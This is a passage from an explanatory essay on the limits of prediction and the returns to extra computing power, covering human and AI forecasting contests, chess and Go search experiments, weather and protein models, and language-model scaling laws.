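In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes by interviewing 40 of the families. They distinguished errors caused by imperfect learning from those that would remain with a perfect model of the same data. A survey that stops at age nine misses what happens to the child at twelve, as well as many earlier events and relationships that matter. The researchers concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even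 with complex algorithms and large datasets.

### How close people are to the limit

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that limits on prediction are also limits on intelligence. Uncertainty grows the further ahead we predict, and past some point extra compute no longer helps. Since good decisions depend on predicting their results, even a vastly more powerful machine might not decide much better than we do.

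Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that these limits are real but argues that people may be far from them. Sotala's evidence includes the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants answered questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new multistage missile before May 10, 2014. The best participants, called superforecasters, did better than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data, although most of the questions were outside the superforecasters' fields. Their average squared error in the first year was 0.125, against 0.185 for other participants. (The project's own scale doubles these numbers.) They also predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away.

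These results show that most forecasters were well short of the limit, but not how far the superforecasters were from it. They also make it risky to infer a limit from the failure of experts. In an earlier study, Tetlock had found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that such forecasting was impossible. The later tournament doesn't refute this, because its questions covered months instead of decades, but it found more skill in political forecasting than the earlier study might have led people to expect.

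The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of claims about superintelligence, think people already perform near the limit of what is possible in some fields. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Their reason was the high irreducible error in such forecasts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who generally disagrees with them, had found no decisive refutation of this prediction when he wrote *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026).

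Even if the possible advantage is as small as they claim, it can add up over many decisions. Suppose a gambler wins 51% of even-money bets and stakes 2% of their money each time. After 100 bets, the gambler will typically be only about 2% richer, far too little to distinguish skill from luck. After 10,000 bets, the gambler will typically have about seven times the starting amount.

AI systems can place many more bets than people can. Alexander reports that the founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. An AI can study hundreds of bets every week, while a person may need several hours to find and analyse one. But the founder didn't expect to do it again, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for the rest. A small edge also helps little when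 someone faces a decision only once, such as whether to start a war.

### The forecasting contests of 2026

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the spring Cup, people had taken the first two places and a Preseen bot had come third. According to Alexander, forecasters on the site had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Shortly before it ended, a bot led the best human by 661 points to 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

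A win in the Cup is weak evidence that AI is better than the best people. The contest has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. With many entrants, the winner is probably lucky as well as skilful.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten bots with the best results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of zero means a tie. If the professionals gave that outcome a probability of 70%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave it about 57%.

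The table lists the bot team's average scores from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the bots shrank from 20 points to 0.26 in little over a year. The professionals were still ahead in the summer of 2026, but equally good teams would differ by at least that much by luck about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ in skill, because scores vary so much between questions that a true lead of about 6 points for either side would also fit the result. Four of the ten professionals individually did better than every bot.

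The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another comparison called ForecastBench, reported a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). For some of the questions, forecasters can see the current price on a betting market, which serves as the market's forecast. In a pseudonymous post, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that no forecaster had reliably beaten these prices, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Anyone can match the prices by copying them, so a tie between AI models and superforecasters may only mean that both stayed close to the market.

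Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also disputes the claim of parity. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will repeat the market's overreactions to news, and gives an example in which the superforecasters correctly held firm. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection could be tested on questions that have no visible market price.

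### A shared ceiling or two crossing lines

A tie between people and AI in prediction scores could mean that both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or that AI is passing through the human level as it improves. Their scores should stay level from now on if the first explanation is right, while AI should soon be clearly ahead if the second is.

When two forecasters are equally accurate but disagree, neither has reached the floor set by chance, because the average of their forecasts is more accurate than either. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, the professionals say 60% and the bots say 80%. Both forecasts have an expected squared error of 0.22, but their average, 70%, has an expected squared error of 0.21. In general, the squared error of the average is lower than the mean of the two separate squared errors by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts.

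The two Metaculus teams did disagree. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reports that in the spring, the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This suggests some room for improvement, though it may not be much, since even a disagreement of 20 percentage points in the example leaves a gain of only 0.01.

The speed of recent progress also supports the view that the lines are crossing. Alexander's follow-up post, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives rough scores on a scale where random guessing gets −20 and an average person gets 0. The best specialised AI gets about 30 and professional superforecasters get about 35. Bots had been gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's version of this scale, and at that rate they would close the five-point gap in about six months. But the scale has no known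 maximum, and extrapolating from past scores can't reveal a ceiling that the bots haven't reached yet.

By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. It is still uncertain how well they handle other types, including conditional questions such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander had written in July that bots should be well beyond the best human forecasters on traditional questions within a year if the trend continued. If they instead levelled off near the best human scores, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would look much stronger. He expected two more years of results to settle the matter.

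## Chess, Go, weather and proteins: what ten times the computing power bought

A chess program can't search to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates who stands better in the positions it reaches. More compute lets it look further. Since the 1970s, programmers have measured how much stronger this makes the program, so chess has one of the longest records of returns to compute.

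### Searching a tree of moves

If every position has b legal moves, there are b positions after one ply, b² after two and b^d after d plies. A simple program scores all the final positions, for example by counting the pieces on each side, and then works backwards, assuming each side chooses its best move.

If each position has b legal moves, searching d plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means scoring b^d positions. A program that can score C positions therefore reaches a depth of d = log C / log b. Ten times the compute adds 1/log₁₀ b plies, however large C already is. With b = 40, the program's search depth rises from 3.7 plies at a million positions to 4.4 at ten million.

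Programs can skip many of these positions without changing the result. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It tries a second move and sees that the first reply it examines wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. This method, alpha-beta pruning, skips the most positions when the program examines good moves first. In the ideal case, the number of positions examined falls to about the square root of b^d, which is like replacing a base of 40 with 6.3. In *Hardware vs Software*, michiguel quotes a programmer who put the base at 40 without pruning and 6 with it.

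With a base of 6, a million evaluations reach 7.7 plies and ten million reach 9.0. Pruning has doubled the depth, so ten times the compute adds 1.3 plies instead of 0.6, but depth still grows only with the logarithm of compute. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) attributes the linear gain in chess programs' strength to computers getting exponentially faster while the number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with depth. This explanation works only if each extra ply adds about the same number of Elo points.

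### Programs that play against themselves

In 1982 Ken Thompson had copies of Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play each other, with one copy searching one ply (a single move by one player) deeper. The copies were otherwise identical, so the score measured the value of the extra ply. Others repeated the experiment with their own programs, some of them varying the thinking time or speed instead of the depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results.

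| Year | Program | Games per match | Average Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Belle | 20 | 246 per ply |
| 1983 | Belle | 20 | 217 per ply |
| 1988 | TechMate | 32 or more | 156 per doubling of time |
| 1990 | Hitech | 16 | 195 per ply |
| 1990 | Lotech (Hitech with less chess knowledge) | 16 | 232 per ply |
| 1994 | Zugzwang | 50 | 109 per doubling of speed |
| 1996 | Phoenix | 20 | 228 per ply |
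| 1997 | The Turk | 80 | about 200 per ply |

If an extra ply takes six times the compute, 200 points per ply is about 260 points for each tenfold increase.

None of these experiments showed a clear decline in gains at greater depths, and The Turk's gains even grew from six plies on. This was surprising, because extra plies had brought smaller and smaller gains in Othello and checkers. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors that the effect didn't show.

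Heinz was not convinced by this argument and thought all the matches were too short to settle the question. If the deeper copy scores 15 points out of 20, or 75%, that corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 480. Such results would fit both a steady gain of 200 points per ply and a gain that halves as the search deepens. With the same percentage score over 1,000 games, the interval shrinks to between 167 and 217 points. Heinz estimated that a match needs at least 1,000 games to detect diminishing returns.

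Heinz then ran seven such matches with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. The experiment took 17,150 games, including a 2,500-game match between identical copies to check that the openings were fair to both sides.

| Search depths | Deeper copy won | Draws | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 137 |
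| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 84 |

The gains in the last four matches were smaller than those in the first two, with 95% confidence. The deeper copy lost about 11% of its games throughout, but it won fewer and drew more as the matches progressed. Heinz could not determine the exact rate of decline, and other programs might behave differently. If the pattern is general, chess strength grows even more slowly than the logarithm of compute, because depth grows with the logarithm and each extra ply adds less strength than the one before.

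A different kind of experiment seemed to show little sign of diminishing returns. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies. From 9 to 14 plies, each extra ply changed the move Crafty rated best in about 15% to 17% of the positions, with hardly any decline. But switching moves helps little if the two moves are almost equally good. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns depended on how good the position was for one side and on how well the program evaluated positions.

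### The same test with neural networks

Many newer programs use a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. They usually search some lines more deeply than others, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeatedly follows a promising line to a position it has not yet examined, evaluates that position, and uses the result to decide where to search next.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small program of this kind for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then tested it against Stockfish 13 using different numbers of searches per move. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases in searches added 469, 189 and 137 points.

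Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the drop after the first step is clear, but the difference between 189 and 137 could be chance. At the two largest budgets, several searches also ran at once, which reduces strength somewhat because each search starts without the results of the others. The true decline may therefore be a little smaller.

Alsakka (2026), in *Efficient Thinking*, found no flattening in a similar test. Going from 800 to 12,800 searches per move added 233 points, or about 58 per doubling. That is 193 points per tenfold increase, almost the same as Braun's figure for a similar range. But the ratings had margins of 76 to 115 points, which could easily hide a decline in the gain per doubling. Such margins had already proved misleading in an earlier test, where a modified search seemed to match the ordinary one while running 4.8 times faster. Thousands of direct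 games showed that it was about 200 points weaker with the same number of searches.

Go programs also showed diminishing gains before neural networks became dominant. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected results for Pachi, MoGo and FatMan. Around the middle of the range, doubling the compute added about 100 Elo points, and further doublings added less.

### Sixty years of records

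Self-play shows how compute affects a single program. To study whole fields, Neil Thompson and colleagues collected historical records of how the five fields in their study progressed as their computers improved. They fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, and its slope is the average gain for each tenfold increase.

| Field | Data points | Change per tenfold increase in compute | Share of variation explained |
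|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | −0.33°F error | 94% |
| Temperature forecasts, 7 days ahead | 18 | −0.30°F error | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | +6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling | 33 | +43 percentage points in success rate | 85% |

The chess data run from a 1957 program on an IBM mainframe to the 2019 computer championship. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones come from games between programs. On average, ratings rose by 38 points a year and the programs examined 38% more positions per second each year. The estimate of 242 points is close to what IBM's engineers had expected when they planned the hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They had counted on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.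 (Because Elo is itself logarithmic, the same line is a power law in playing strength, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out.)

For Go, Thompson and colleagues worked out ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the number of stones the program received as a head start. They used data from 1990 onwards, when the compute used by Go programs was doubling roughly every year. Compute explains less of the variation in ratings than it does in chess. One likely reason is that methods changed abruptly, first with Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 and then with neural networks.

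The weather data come from NOAA, the American weather agency. The agency's average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Its computing power rose nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each one affects its neighbours. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions makes eight times as many, so the work rises by at least a factor of eight. Between 1979 and 2016, the European forecasting centre reduced the width of its boxes from 210 km to 9 km. By the same rule, making boxes 23 times smaller in every dimension would take nearly 13,000 times the compute. Detail therefore follows a power law, growing at best with the cube root of compute. That is much faster than search depth in chess, which grows with the logarithm of compute. But finer boxes remove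 only part of the forecast error, and chaos limits how accurate any model can be with imperfect measurements.

Meteorologists would like grid boxes 1 km wide, more vertical layers and more variables, which would take about 2,000 times the compute. If the fitted line continued that far, the error in three-day temperature forecasts would fall by about 1.1°F.

The protein-folding task is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. A moderate-sized protein could in principle fold in around 10³⁰⁰ ways. Researchers compete in a contest called CASP, whose organisers compare each prediction with the shape measured in a laboratory and score the match from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues used the hardest category, in which predictors have no similar known protein to use as a template.

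To decide where to drill, oil companies use computers to map underground rock from the echoes of sound waves. For BP, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a 43-percentage-point higher success rate in exploratory offshore wells, after adjusting for the fact that companies find the easiest oil first.

### Weaknesses of the records

Compute and methods both improved over these decades, so a line fitted to compute alone attributes the gains from both to compute. Suppose chess hardware gets ten times faster every five years, adding 25 Elo points a year, and better algorithms add another 25. Ratings then rise by 250 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and compute explains 100% of the variation, although half of the gain came from algorithms. The high percentages in the table therefore don't measure how much compute contributed.

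Thompson and colleagues accept that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use faster machines. Their main evidence that compute causes the improvement comes from experiments by engineers. NOAA, for example, can test the value of a computer twice as fast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They also argue that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that compute matters, but not that the amounts in the table are right.

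A stricter test in an appendix to their study compares changes in compute and performance from one data point to the next, rather than their levels, which removes any shared upward trend. The gain per tenfold increase in compute falls to 93 Elo points in chess and is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. In Go it is still 209 points. For drilling it halves, to 22 percentage points. Among weather forecasts, those for three days ahead still show a significant effect, of 0.21°F, but those for four to seven days ahead do not. This test may be too strict, since programmers can take years to make full use of a new machine.

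The chess figures have an extra problem because they measure compute in positions searched per second. Better code can raise that number on the same chip, and a neural network can lower it by spending more calculation on each position.

The protein result rests on five systems, the only ones for which Thompson and colleagues found usable compute figures in about 200 papers from the contests. Two of the five were AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, neural networks from DeepMind. The researchers had to estimate the compute for the first AlphaFold by multiplying another system's figure by four.

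They also had data from Rosetta@home, a project that applied the same method to the same proteins with different amounts of compute. They describe the gain on the hardest proteins as 3% for each tenfold increase in compute, but their regression coefficient corresponds to only 0.3 points out of 100. Both figures are less than half of the 6.7 points in the main analysis, which suggests that much of the progress between systems came from better methods.

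The drilling result is the hardest to trust. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this alone would have raised the success rate by about 230 points, but a success rate can't rise by more than 100. The fitted model offsets this with a downward trend of 14 points a year, and once Thompson and colleagues remove that trend, some of the adjusted success rates are above 100%. BP's compute also grew very steadily, so the effect of more compute is hard to separate from the effect of time. The analysis also covers only BP. Thompson and colleagues had planned to include four companies, but they had too little data for two and didn't trust the figures for Chevron, whose success rate often jumped between 0% and 100%.

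### Old programs on new computers

Ed Felten argued against an intelligence explosion using a graph of chess ratings over time, which Princeton's CITP published in 2018. The ratings of the best programs followed a nearly straight line from the 1980s onwards. Felten pointed out that computing capacity and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially during this period.

Ratings rose by about 50 points a year. Hardware doubled in speed every 18 months, or about tenfold every five years, so ratings rose 250 points per tenfold increase if hardware accounted for the whole rise. If better algorithms contributed an equal factor, the combined improvement was a hundredfold every five years, and each factor of ten was worth only 125 points. Counting algorithms therefore lowers the estimated return, which strengthens Felten's point about diminishing returns. It also means that ratings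 could keep rising for a while if hardware stopped improving.

Gains in chess seem to have slowed since then. Stockfish was rated 3,547 in July 2021, according to Thompson and colleagues, and 3,652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Both ratings come from the same organisation and imply a gain of about 22 points a year. Part of the slowdown may come from changes in the rating method or from Stockfish nearing perfect play.

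Grace estimated that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress in chess, though the evidence was very noisy. Grace used published experiments to estimate how many rating points a doubling of hardware speed added, and credited software with the rest of the gain. In 2008, for example, a Swedish association that rates chess programs moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a newer operating system. Programs gained 120 points on average. The faster processors accounted for between 0 and 30 of these, depending on how much came from the other changes, while chess programmers usually assumed 60. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) repeats Grace's warning that such estimates may overstate the progress of algorithms in general, because people tend to study problems on which progress has been fast.

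A more direct approach is to run new programs on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a LessWrong post by hippke, simulated this by limiting Stockfish 8 to the number of positions that slower machines could have examined. It estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level, about 2,850, on an ordinary 1994 PC with a 100 MHz processor. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov three years later, used 480 special chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second. The newer algorithms reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, equivalent to a little over ten years of hardware progress. Their advantage shrank on even older machines, since no program can do much with very few calculations.

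The reverse test runs old programs on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) gave Rebel 6, rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz PC in the mid-1990s, about 200 times as much compute. Rebel then played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on equal hardware, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From this score, hippke calculated that the new hardware had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or about 120 for each tenfold increase in compute. This is half the gain that Thompson and colleagues found in the historical record.

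Stockfish 13 on a modern PC was rated 1,215 points above Rebel on its original machine. Faster hardware closed only 23% of this gap, and better software closed the other 77%. The split was more even between 2013 and 2021, when typical good processors became about eight times faster, which closed half of the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage describes hardware's share, because extra compute helps an old program less and less while better algorithms keep adding to the total gain. The share also depends on whether we improve the software or the hardware first.

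In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano pointed out that some of the progress in software consists of adapting programs to larger computers. Rebel's author wrote it for a machine that could examine about 90,000 positions per move. Nobody at the time had much reason to work out how a program should use 17 million, so Rebel may use the extra compute less well than a program designed for modern machines. In hippke's tests, Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions. Part of this factor is a reduction in compute that would have helped in the 1990s, and part is better use of abundant compute. To separate them, Christiano proposed measuring how much less compute a new program needs to match an old one on old hardware, and how much more an old program needs to match a new one on new hardware.

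Developing better software also takes compute. The Stockfish project keeps thousands of processor cores running to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year, according to *Chessformer* (2026). Programmers in 1994 could not have done this, so they might not have found Stockfish 8's methods even though their computers could have run them. Programs that use neural networks depend even more on compute during development. A reader of Christiano's post noted that the Go program KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on one processor core without looking ahead at all, a level older Go programs can't reach even on large computing clusters. KataGo can play this well on one core because its training used a great deal of compute.

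A better network design can improve a chess program without a larger network or a longer search. *Chessformer* describes a new design for the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, one of Stockfish's main rivals. The new network was slightly smaller than the old one but raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points in matches of 2,000 games. At 120 to 240 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the same gain from computing power alone would have taken about three to seven times as much. For comparison, 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to version 17, added about 46 points.

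### Learned models of weather and proteins

Machine learning has changed the relation between compute and accuracy even more in weather forecasting than in chess. Google DeepMind's GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single machine. On most measures it was more accurate than the leading physics-based model, which runs on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. On Thompson and colleagues' line, less compute should have meant larger errors, but that line described a different family of methods from GraphCast's.

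Most of the computing has moved from forecasting to training. DeepMind trained GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. In the same chip time, the finished model could make more than a million forecasts. GraphCast also depends on physics-based models. Researchers used one to turn decades of scattered measurements into the complete weather maps GraphCast learned from, and its real forecasts still start from a map of the current weather made in the same way. The computing saved across the whole system is therefore smaller than the very large saving on each forecast suggests.

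In protein research, too, knowledge learned from data replaced much of the calculation. Simulating the forces that fold a protein takes so much calculation that one project, Folding@home, used spare time on about 100,000 processors around the world. AlphaFold 2 can predict the shape of a typical protein in minutes on one graphics processor, after about eleven days of training on 128 processor cores. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. At a gain of no more than 3 points per tenfold increase in computing power, Rosetta@home's unchanged method would have needed at least ten billion times as much computing power to improve by 30 points.

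## Language models: what scaling laws say about returns

A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers split the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to give a probability to every token that might come next. They call this first stage *pretraining* and measure its progress with the *loss*, which is lower when the predictions are better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, averaged over all those tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/400 has a loss of ln 400, or about 6. At 1/20 the loss is about 3, and at 1 it is zero.

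The historical records from chess and weather forecasting combine the effects of faster hardware and better methods. Developers of language models can largely separate these effects by training a series of models in the same way and changing only the size of the model or the amount of text. They then fit a formula, called a *scaling law*, to the losses.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early example in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that

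L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1. They found similar power laws for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with an exponent of 0.076, and for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095. The compute law held over a range of more than a millionfold, so a developer could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it. Kaplan's team noted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero.

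Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put that levelling-off into the formula. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), introduced a model named Chinchilla, and the law took its name:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to its results: A is about 406, B is about 411, α is 0.34, β is 0.28 and E is 1.69. E is the irreducible error in text. After "She named the cat", for example, many names are possible, and even a reader who knows everything about English can't be sure which comes next. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited training text.

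Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Chinchilla required roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.94 (1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, with each term rounded). The first term, E, makes up 87% of that loss, and no amount of compute can remove it.

For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is lowest at the model size where a slight increase would lower the N term by as much as the lost text would raise the D term. If developers choose the best size for each amount of compute, both terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the reducible loss (the part above E) is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154). Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

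### What it takes to halve the loss

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord worked out what the 2020 exponent means for accuracy, which he defined as 1 divided by the loss, so that halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows with the 0.05th power of compute, so the compute needed grows with the twentieth power of accuracy. Doubling the accuracy takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. In OpenAI's graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises by a factor of a million. The same calculation gives a factor of about 9,000 for parameters and 1,500 for text.

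Computer scientists usually regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the result, and intractable if they grow exponentially. The 2020 law describes a tractable problem by that rule, but Ord pointed out that the powers for tractable problems are rarely higher than 3. His arithmetic is correct, but there are other reasonable ways to measure accuracy. When the loss halves from 6 to 3, the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 1/400 to 1/20, a twentyfold improvement.

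Ord also claimed that the Chinchilla results, if anything, make the picture worse. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Chinchilla's curve of loss against compute bends upwards away from such a line, so each improvement takes more compute than a power law would predict. But a constant like E would produce a bend of this kind even if the learnable part of the loss followed a perfect power law. The table starts both laws at Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 to show the effect. (The two teams used different text and tokens, so the comparison is only an illustration.)

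| Compute | Loss under the 2020 law | Loss under the Chinchilla law | Part of the Chinchilla loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.78 | 0.09 |

Ord is right that halving the total loss of 1.94 takes a million times the compute under the 2020 law. Under the Chinchilla law it can't be done, because 0.97 is below the irreducible loss, E. Returns are much better for the part of the loss that a model can reduce by learning. The Chinchilla exponent for that part is 0.154, about three times the 2020 law's 0.05, so halving it takes only about 90 times the compute. According to Ord, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He considered this a very large increase in compute for one visible step, but under the Chinchilla law it removes nearly half of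 the remaining reducible loss.

How much further the loss can fall is uncertain, because nobody can directly observe E, the floor below which it cannot go. The Chinchilla team inferred E from the shape of the curve. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024, they got about 1.82. With a floor that high, only about 0.12 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 would have been reducible.

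### Rarer and rarer patterns

Even an exponent of 0.154 is small. One explanation is that each further pattern a model learns is rarer in text than the last. Almost every sentence uses basic grammar, while the birthplace of a minor poet may come up once in a billion words. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn many separate patterns, starting with the ones that help most often.

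Suppose the kth most frequent pattern helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^1.3. After a model has learned the n most frequent patterns, the reducible loss is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.3. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, halving that loss takes ten times as many patterns, and therefore ten times as many parameters if every pattern takes up the same space. It also takes about twenty times as much text, because the rarest of the new patterns appears only a twentieth as often as the rarest of the old ones (10^1.3 is about 20), and the model needs to see each pattern enough times to learn it. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it increases about 200 times.

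The value 1.3 is only an illustration, but it implies exponents of 0.30 for parameters and 0.23 for text, not far from Chinchilla's 0.34 and 0.28. Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task made of many small problems with known frequencies. The network learned each problem quite suddenly, but the total loss still fell smoothly because there were so many problems. The evidence from real language models is less direct because nobody has a list of the patterns in ordinary text. Other theories derive the exponent from the geometry of the data.

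### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

After pretraining, developers can use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely. They can also let the finished model work longer on each answer, which uses more *test-time compute*. OpenAI combined the two in its first reasoning model, o1. Its announcement included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for elite high-school students, one plotted against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Ord pointed out that both show logarithmic returns.

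Logarithmic returns arise naturally when some problems are far harder than others. Suppose a model can check its own answers, and each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success on a tenth of the problems, 1 in 100 on another tenth, 1 in 1,000 on another, and so on. Ten attempts will then solve most of the easiest group, a hundred will solve most of the next, and each tenfold increase in attempts will add roughly another tenth of the problems. This is a simplification, because a reasoning model does more than repeat independent attempts.

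A percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, since it stops at 100. Researchers therefore often fit an S-shaped curve, such as

score = M/(1 + (h/x)^s),

where x is the compute or time spent, M is the highest score the method can reach, h is the amount that gives half of M, and s sets how steep the curve is. With M = 100, h = 8 and s = 1, the score is 11 at x = 1, and successive doublings of x add 9, 13, 17, 17, 13 and 9 points. Someone who saw only the middle of the curve would conclude that returns were logarithmic, and would not see M coming.

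Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves of this type to reinforcement-learning runs that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time in total. Some changes to the training method raised the highest reachable score, while many others only let the model approach it with less compute. ByteDance's research group Seed found the same shape in *EdgeBench* (2026), which covers 134 tasks and about 38,000 hours of interaction between AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and their environments. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of time explained 99.8% of the variation in the average score. However, this fit describes an average over many tasks, and hours of interaction are only a rough proxy for compute.

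Pretraining loss does not reflect any of these gains. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), using data from OpenAI and Anthropic. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, lists the figures.

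| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

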